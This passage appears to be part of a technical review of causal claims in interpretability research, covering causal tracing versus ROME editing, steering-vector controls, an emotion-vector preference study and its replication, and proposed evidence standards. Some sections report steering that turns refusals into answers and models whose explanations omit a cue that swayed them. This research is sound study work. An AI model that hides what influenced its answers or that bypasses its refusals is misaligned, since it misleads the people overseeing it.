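Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. For each fact and layer, they measured how much of the right answer's lost probability returned when they restored the MLP outputs around that layer. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at the same layer and measured how much its probability rose, as a share of the maximum possible rise. Across facts, the correlation between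 the two measures was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers.

They also predicted editing success from the choice of layer, the tracing effect or both.

| Predictors | R² |
|---|---|
| Layer | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

Tracing explained about 2% of the variation that the choice of layer left over, but there was little left to explain. ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation probably lies between the last layer and the rest. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other editing goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these broader tests, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the edit used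 the same noisy inputs as the tracing.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers contribute. They conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions, so the weak correlation doesn't make the tracing results wrong.

| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Which activations can restore the right answer after noise has removed it? |
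| Ablation | Which components does the model need for the answer in an otherwise normal run? |
| Editing success | Where can a change to the weights produce a new answer? |
| Side effects of editing | Where can such a change leave other knowledge intact? |

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) examined whether a successful edit shows where a behaviour is located. They used probes to find the 16 of 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model that best separated true answers from false ones. Simple steering vectors made the model more truthful when applied to these heads than to random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). But Wang and Veitch had used the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the steering vectors, so a head with noisy data would have had both a poor probe and a poor vector. When they instead trained the best possible edit for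 each set of heads, random heads often did as well as the selected ones. They also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and for five of them, editing that head alone matched fine-tuning across the whole model. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour is located where the edit was made.

Later results on causal tracing are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) studied models that fill in masked words instead of generating text from left to right. The rank correlation between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 in one model, LLaDA, but 0.33 in another, Dream, because editing worked over a much wider range of layers in Dream. Tracing, ablation and gradient scores agreed closely in both models. The 0.98 correlation doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because each of Park and Jo's data points represents a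 range of layers, averaged over many facts. Tracing can identify the right region on average without helping to choose a layer for a particular fact.

Unstable measurements may be part of the reason. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for exploring such edits, traced the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. If rewording a prompt can shift the layer a fact is traced to by up to eight, that layer will correlate weakly with anything else.

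More detailed localization may still improve editing. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) introduced an editing method that selects individual neurons. It succeeded more often than methods based on causal tracing and disturbed unrelated facts less, although the methods may differ in more than where they edit. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) edited facts about athletes. Editing parts chosen by causal tracing removed the old answers completely, but editing parts chosen by a manual study of the mechanism did less damage to the model's other abilities. When the paper edited a broader set of facts, the choice of location made almost no difference to scores on a general knowledge test.

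## What a causal reading requires

The prediction, reliance and mechanism claims need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Scores match effects in sign, order and size for components that played no part in choosing the method | Large errors in a random sample of new components |
| Reliance | Removing the component's normal contribution on ordinary prompts changes the behaviour, either alone or together with its backups | Removing comparable components does as much damage |
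| Mechanism | Changing an intermediate step changes the later steps as the explanation predicts | A change to a supposedly essential step has no effect further on |

One could test the mechanism of induction heads by writing the trace of B into the position of another token, D. If the two-step explanation is right, the model should then continue the sequence with D.

### Observed activation and assigned strength

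A researcher can plot how behaviour varies with a direction in two ways. The first is to run many prompts, record how active the direction is on each, and plot behaviour against activation. The second is to steer the same prompts along the direction at several chosen strengths and plot behaviour against strength. Only the second is a dose-response experiment, because the researcher assigns the doses. The first is observational, so confounders can shape the curve.

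Suppose a model's output is M = 0.8u + 2d, where u and d are two features. Across ordinary prompts, u has a standard deviation of 1 and d is always zero. A third feature, w from the earlier example, has no effect on M. It also has a standard deviation of 1, and its correlation with u is 0.9.

| Direction | Slope over observed activation | Slope over assigned strength |
|---|---|---|
| u | 0.80 | 0.80 |
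| w | 0.72 | 0 |
| d | No curve, because d never varies | 2.00 |

Steering shows that w is unused, but the dose-response curve is steepest for d, which contributes nothing to any ordinary output. The curve shows that a direction can move the output, but it doesn't show that the model ordinarily uses that direction. To estimate ordinary use, a researcher can multiply the curve's slope by the direction's normal spread, which gives 0.8 for u and 0 for d. Another method is to remove the direction's normal activation and measure how much the output changes.

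Real models also have directions that track a property without controlling the answer. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied how models treat a wrong answer from an outside source. If a calculator gives 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, the last digit matches that of the right answer, 127, so checking the last digit would rule out 138 but not 137. They looked for a direction that separates answers that pass such quick checks from answers that fail. They could read the distinction from held-out items in both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with scores of 0.84 and 0.75, against about 0.47 for shuffled labels. Steering along the direction changed only Gemma's decisions, even though the property was easier to read in Llama.

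In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) compared six candidate directions for refusal in Qwen3-1.7B. One separated refusals from confident wrong answers as well as any other, but had the weakest effect when Kazei steered with it.

### Controls for a steering curve

Adding a large enough vector in any direction to a model's activations can change what it writes, so the basic control is a random vector of the same length. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell true answers from false ones on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They added the probe's direction to the activations of Qwen2-7B while it answered 617 held-out questions. As the strength rose from −5 to 5, the error rate fell steadily from 0.61 to 0.52, a drop of 9.1 points. A random direction changed the error rate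 by −0.8 points and an orthogonal one by −0.3.

With 617 questions, the difference between two error rates has a margin of error of at most about 5.5 points, so the swing is unlikely to be chance. Cho and colleagues made the orthogonal direction by taking a random direction and removing the part that lies along the learned one. In a space with thousands of dimensions, that part is typically around 2% of the random vector's length, so the two control vectors are almost the same and provide less evidence than two independent controls would.

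Results in five other models were similar, with swings of 2.8 to 10.0 points across all six. The gap between the learned and orthogonal directions was at least 4.1 points in every model. In the model with the 2.8-point swing, the orthogonal control must therefore have moved the error rate at least 1.3 points the other way, which accounts for part of that gap.

Cho and colleagues also erased the direction, which reduced the probe's accuracy to chance. They call the direction necessary for detection, and the test shows only that. To show that the model relies on the direction, they would need to measure the model's own error rate after the erasure.

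Steering along a random direction can also change the measured outcome. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which steered stories towards or away from social events, a random direction lowered the measured share by 6.6 points at one high strength and 7.8 at another. At the first of these strengths, steering towards social events raised the share by 23.7 points relative to the random direction and 17.1 relative to no steering. Steering away from them lowered it by 17.8 and 24.4 points, respectively. Steering towards social events therefore had the larger effect relative to the random direction, but the smaller effect relative to no steering.

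One random direction can't show how much random directions vary. Kawada and Kellis used ten for each of six models, but a learned direction that was no better than random would still beat all ten with probability 1 in 11, or 9%. A rank test at the 5% level needs at least 19 random directions.

The ratio of the learned direction's effect to the control's effect is commonly reported, but it is meaningless when the control's effect is near zero. Kawada and Kellis measured effects on the difference in log-probability between the suggested answer and the right one. The largest change at any layer in Llama was 0.186. If a random direction had changed the difference by 0.05, the ratio would be 3.7, although a change of 0.186 multiplies the odds by only 1.2. Kawada and Kellis therefore required both a ratio of at least 3 and a change of at least 1.0, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. Eighteen layers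 in Gemma met both criteria, and the largest change was 4.1. When Gemma wrote its answers freely, the share of suggested answers it accepted rose from 37% to 53% over seven intervention strengths. With the random direction, the share rose by 1.5 points.

The control also needs the same tuning as the learned direction. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) found that random directions and single neurons rarely steered a model at a fixed strength, but could steer it effectively when the strength was fitted to the context. Comparing a tuned direction with an untuned control would attribute the effect of the tuning to the direction.

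#### Strength and side effects

The strengths in a steering curve should stay close to values that occur in ordinary runs. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at standard strengths. A strength of 8 almost always moved the logit difference, but often made the text incoherent or irrelevant. Kazei reports strengths as multiples of the activation's length. Below 1, three random directions and one from shuffled labels did not change the results for Qwen3-1.7B, but above 1 a random direction could turn refusals into answers. Kawada and Kellis steered at up to three times the activation's length, so their results depend heavily on the random controls.

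Kazei's experiment also shows why the choice of output matters. At 0.9 times the activation's length, 97% of 30 previously wrong answers opened with words typical of a refusal, but only 30% were refusals when read in full. Forcing the model to start with those words, without changing its activations, produced about the same share of refusals. The direction therefore seems to control only the opening words, with ordinary text generation producing any refusal that follows. Measuring the opening words alone would have greatly overstated the direction's control over refusal.

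Effects on unrelated outputs indicate whether a direction is specific. At the same dose, the share of Kazei's previously correct answers that remained correct fell from 100% to 57%. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) steered Gemma-2-9B towards explaining things by analogy. Random vectors of the same length left the model's quality score at about 3.2, while the analogy vector raised it to 3.9. The vector also added analogies on creative-writing prompts that didn't call for them, without making the text less fluent. These results are evidence against general damage, but the uncalled-for analogies also show that the vector overrides whatever normally determines when the model uses one.

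#### Held-out predictions of order and size

A researcher who picks an intervention's layer, direction and strengths after seeing the results can nearly always find an effect that grows with strength. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, avoided this by fixing its predictions before testing them on 192 held-out errors by Llama-3.3-70B. It predicted that subtracting a direction at layers 77 and 79 would lower the model's lead for one sign over the other, and that a stronger subtraction would lower it more.

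| Layer | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 2 predicted from strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | −0.437 | −0.891 | −0.874 |
| 79 | −0.860 | −1.723 | −1.720 |

Both predictions held, and the same subtraction at layers 30 and 50 had almost no effect. The linear prediction in the last column is a stricter test than order alone, because two doses in the right order are weak evidence of a dose-response relation. The close match is less surprising at these late layers than it would be earlier, since few of the model's 80 layers remain to make the response nonlinear.

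### Anthropic's emotion study

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) combined observed correlations with assigned steering in one experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories in which characters felt each of 171 emotions. To get one vector per emotion, they averaged the activations over that emotion's stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed the main patterns of variation found in neutral text.

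To measure the model's preferences, the researchers wrote 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They asked the model to choose between every pair, in both orders, and converted the 4,032 choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. They also asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured how active each emotion vector was on the words describing the activity. Across the activities, the correlation between a vector's activation and Elo was 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile".

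These correlations are observational. The description of a fraud could activate the "hostile" vector and, by a separate route, lead the model to reject the activity. To test for a causal effect, Sofroniew and colleagues steered half of the activities with one vector at a time and left the other half unchanged. They used 35 vectors, each at half the average length of an activation. "Blissful" raised the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a steered activity in an otherwise even contest would win 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across emotions, the original correlations and the steering effects were themselves correlated, with r = 0.85.

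The steering result supports a causal reading in a way that more correlations could not. The descriptions stayed the same and only the added vector changed, so the content of the activities can't explain the shift in preferences. The 35 vectors also serve as controls for one another. If steering only disrupted the model, vectors of equal strength wouldn't move preferences in opposite directions, in an order that the earlier correlations predicted.

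But the experiment is weaker evidence that the model ordinarily relies on these vectors, because the steering was much larger than the natural variation. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, gives the range of "blissful" activations in the original plot as −0.02 to 0.04. If these are cosine similarities, as Hong treats them, the activities differed by at most about 0.06 of an activation's length along that vector. Steering added 0.5, about eight times that range, at several layers. If the response were linear, the natural range would account for about 25 Elo points, but the two activities above differ by nearly 1,900.

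That figure could be far too low, because the response may flatten at high strengths and many related emotion vectors rise and fall together. A direct test would remove the normal activation along these vectors and measure how much the model's preferences shrink.

### One valence axis as an alternative

The r of 0.85 could come from a single axis that runs from unpleasant to pleasant, which psychologists call *valence*, even though it seems to support 35 separate findings, one for each emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the main axis among their vectors accounts for 26% of the variance and correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness. The calculations below are an analysis of this possibility, not results from the study.

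Suppose that only the valence axis p affects preferences. Each emotion vector, scaled to length 1, is then

v = s·p + √(1 − s²)·q

where s is the emotion's position on the axis and q is a part that has no effect on preferences. Steering with v changes Elo in proportion to s. If activations vary equally along p and q and are unrelated, the correlation between the vector's activation and Elo is also proportional to s. Plotting one against the other would give r = 1, although the model responds to nothing but valence. It doesn't matter that the axis holds only 26% of the variance, because the other 74% may have no influence on preferences.

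Even a division of the emotions into two groups would be enough to produce a high overall correlation. Suppose that half of the emotions have an average correlation with Elo of 0.5 and an average steering effect of 150, and the other half have averages of −0.5 and −150. Suppose also that within each group the standard deviations are 0.2 and 75, and the two quantities are unrelated. Across all the emotions, r is still 0.83.

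A partial correlation could help to separate the explanations. If valence had a correlation of 0.9 with both quantities, the partial correlation would be (0.85 − 0.81)/(1 − 0.81) = 0.21. With 35 emotions, its 95% interval would run from −0.14 to 0.51, so the data might not settle the question. A more informative experiment would be to subtract the valence axis from every vector, rescale the remainders to equal length, and steer again. If the effects still followed the original correlations, the vectors would carry more than valence.

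A single valence axis would be consistent with the study's main conclusion. Sofroniew and colleagues expected the model to prefer activities that activate positive emotion vectors, and such an axis would produce that pattern. It would weaken only the more specific reading that "blissful" has a different effect from other pleasant emotions.

### The replication in Llama 3.1 8B

Hong repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with the same number of emotions, the same activities and the same relative steering strength. The correlations reproduced well, but the steering result did not.

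| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with Elo, positive example | 0.71 ("blissful") | 0.70 ("content") |
| Correlation with Elo, "hostile" | −0.74 | −0.71 |
| Elo change from steering, positive example | +212 | −4.6 |
| Elo change from steering, "hostile" | −303 | +0.7 |
| r between correlation and steering effect | 0.85 | −0.962 |

Only 3 of the 35 vectors moved preferences in the expected direction. Anyone who had seen only the first two rows would have predicted the wrong sign for the rest.

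Hong attributes the reversal to the mix of activities. Of the 32 steered activities, 12 came from the unpleasant, misaligned and unsafe categories. Hong's explanation is that positive emotions made the model favour helpful activities slightly more and harmful ones much less, which lowered the average. An earlier version of the replication, with four categories, found a small positive shift for "grateful" (+0.5, compared with −4.5 in the full version). If Hong is right, the 12 activities must have lost at least 12 points each on average. Reporting the shift for each category would test this.

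The size of the effects is harder to explain. Hong notes that Llama's ratings cover a range 3.6 times narrower than Claude's, but the effect of the positive vector was 46 times smaller and the effect of the "hostile" vector more than 400 times smaller. Part of the reason may be that Sofroniew and colleagues steered several middle layers, which their own analysis had identified as the ones that matter for these choices, while Hong steered a single layer two-thirds of the way through the model. By that layer, attention may already have moved most of the relevant information from the description of the activity to later tokens.

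Hong interprets the size of r as confirmation of a "robust causal structure". The effects were consistent in order, but a prediction that gets the sign wrong has failed even when the correlation is high. A single axis would also produce an r of this size. One straight line accounts for 93% of the variation among the 35 steering effects, which leaves little variation that could be specific to an emotion. The choice of vectors may explain part of this fit, because Hong took the 35 with the strongest correlations and so left out emotions in the middle of the range.

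### Proposed standards of evidence

Four recent papers propose rules for causal claims about model internals. The rules address different weaknesses, so a study can satisfy one paper's rules but not another's.

#### Levels of causal claim

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question, using refusal as an example.

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports |
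|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations differ between prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers? | A probe can read refusal from this layer |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | This change affects refusal on the tested prompts |
| Counterfactual | On a particular prompt that got past the model's safeguards, what change would have caused a refusal? | That change would have worked in that run |

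Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at the next. For example, steering can support the claim that a vector controls refusal, but not that the model has an internal refusal variable. The vector may combine several concepts, or act through a route the model doesn't normally use. Joshi and colleagues would want further evidence for such a variable, such as the vector also controlling refusal on new kinds of prompts.

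They annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. That share depends on how they assigned verbs to levels. For example, they counted "encodes" as a word that can imply a counterfactual claim, though many researchers use it to mean only that a probe can read the information.

The third level is also easier to reach in a neural network than in medicine, where nobody can give the same patient both treatments. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and measure the exact effect. The difficulty is deciding what to hold fixed and whether the changed activation corresponds to a concept such as "refusal".

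#### Disclosure of assumptions

In a separate paper also titled *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) ask researchers to state the assumptions under which their results would identify a cause. Economists already do this when they estimate the effect of a policy. For activation patching, the assumptions include that the patch doesn't activate a dormant parallel route and that the chosen output measure captures the behaviour of interest. Under their proposal, a paper would

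1. state in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim;
2. name the strategy that supports the claim;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section;
4. test each core assumption, or state what would count against it;
5. explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

Lin and Liu report that none of the 10 papers in one audit and none of the 30 in another had a section on such assumptions. The larger audit is weak evidence because its coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details, and such a section would appear in the main text. The two coders also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. But the proposal for such sections doesn't depend on these counts. Lin and Liu acknowledge the objection that the sections could become boilerplate, and they would exempt papers that make no causal claim.

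#### Variable-specific null tests

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) proposes a stricter control than a random direction. The experiments used multiple-choice questions with an added sentence in which an expert endorses a wrong option. This cue raised the rate at which three models chose that option by 64 to 68 points, but their explanations seldom mentioned it. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the computation behind the explanation still depended on the cue.

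In the strongest case, a direction reconstructed the differences between cues with an R² of 0.95. Intervening on it had a clearly larger effect than intervening on a random direction that matched the general pattern of the activations. Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels that recorded which option the cue had named and fitted a new direction with the same procedure. This new direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the original effect, so at most 39% could be specific to the cue. With only the random control, the whole effect would have seemed specific to the cue.

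A direction passes the proposed test if three conditions hold:

- its own effect is distinguishable from zero;
- the scrambled direction reproduces less than half of that effect, even at the upper end of the 95% interval;
- the scrambled direction's own effect is close to zero, with a 95% interval that stays between −10% and 10% of the effect of actually changing the cue.

Eftekharizadeh checks the first condition before interpreting the share in the second because the share is unstable when the direction's own effect is close to zero.

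The test also includes a check on the size of each edit. Steering with two vectors of equal length makes equally large changes, but erasing two directions of equal length may not. For example, erasing the first coordinate of the activation (3, 1) removes 3, while erasing the second removes 1. A fourth model passed the test on one measure, but its edits were unequal in this way, so Eftekharizadeh reports the pass without treating it as proof. A failed test means only that the study hasn't established causal use, because the model could use the cue through an untested route.

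#### Sequential tests

Researchers often look at their results while an experiment is running and stop once they are convincing. If there is no effect and a researcher applies a standard 5% test after each of ten equal batches, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, replaces ordinary confidence intervals with *confidence sequences*, which remain valid however often the researcher checks. The simplest version has a margin of

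√[ln(2/δₙ) / (2n)],  δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

for an effect scaled to lie between 0 and 1, where n is the number of tests so far and δ is the permitted error rate. With δ = 0.05 and 2,000 tests, the margin is 0.07. A version that adapts to the variation in the data reduced this to about 0.005 for circuits in GPT-2 Small.

Picking the best of many candidates also requires wider intervals. One correction divides δ by the number of candidates. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, this makes a simple fixed-sample interval about 1.5 times as wide.

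Asiaee's method also requires the researcher to specify which interventions a claim covers, because the result can depend on them. One compressed version of a digit classifier agreed with the original 99% of the time when each internal unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% when the chance was 50%.

A precise estimate of an intervention's effect doesn't identify the mechanism. On the indirect object task, patching three heads restored an estimated 96% of the behaviour, and 110 tests were enough to certify that the true figure was at least 90%. Patching all 13 heads in the largest circuit restored 97%. The certificate for the three-head circuit is valid, but it isn't evidence that the other ten heads play no part. Asiaee describes the method as solving the problem of estimation, not identification, and Lin and Liu's disclosure rules apply to identification. Neither the method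 nor the rules alone would have exposed the scrambled direction in Eftekharizadeh's experiment.

### Rankings as a screening tool

Many uses of attribution scores don't have to meet the requirements for a causal reading. A researcher who only wants a list of components to test can use a score that is badly calibrated, confounded or wrong for most components, as long as enough of the important ones rank near the top. Interventions on the top-ranked components then provide the causal evidence.

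Even a moderate correlation can greatly reduce the number of components a researcher has to patch in such a search. Suppose that scores and effects are jointly normally distributed, and that the researcher patches the 5% of components with the highest scores. The table shows how many of the 1% with the largest effects the researcher would find.

| Pearson correlation | Share of the most important 1% found |
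|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 0.8 | 77% |
| 0.95 | 99% |

With r = 0.5, the search is about seven times as efficient as random testing, but it still misses most of the important components. That may be acceptable for finding one component that can suppress a behaviour, but not for finding a complete circuit, which requires nearly all of the important components.

Researchers can also use scores to direct testing without using them to decide what to exclude. Asiaee suggests using gradient-based scores to choose which interventions to run more often, then weighting the results so that the average still represents every intervention the claim covers. In a test on the digit classifier, a similar scheme roughly doubled the number of tests needed to certify an accurate compressed model, from 64 to 131. Asiaee found such schemes more useful for finding failures.

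The case for screening is part of a broader pragmatic view of interpretability, which Neel Nanda and colleagues set out in 2025. They argue that researchers should judge methods by their success on measurable tasks that stand in for a real goal. Joshi and colleagues reply that such success is informative only if it rules out explanations that would work on the test task but fail on the goal. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoder features, which can fail on new kinds of data. This objection has less force against screening, because the researcher tests each selected component directly, but it still applies when the researcher expects the result to hold for other prompts.

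Selection creates two further problems. The highest measured effects tend to be inflated by chance, so researchers need to measure them again on new prompts. Important components may also be among those left untested. Suppose a researcher patches 500 of 10,000 components, then checks a random 300 of the rest and finds no important ones. The 95% upper limit on the share of the rest that are important is about 3/300, or 1%, so as many as 95 important components could remain among the other 9,500. A larger random sample would lower that limit, and researchers can use the reliability score to choose which low estimates to check first.
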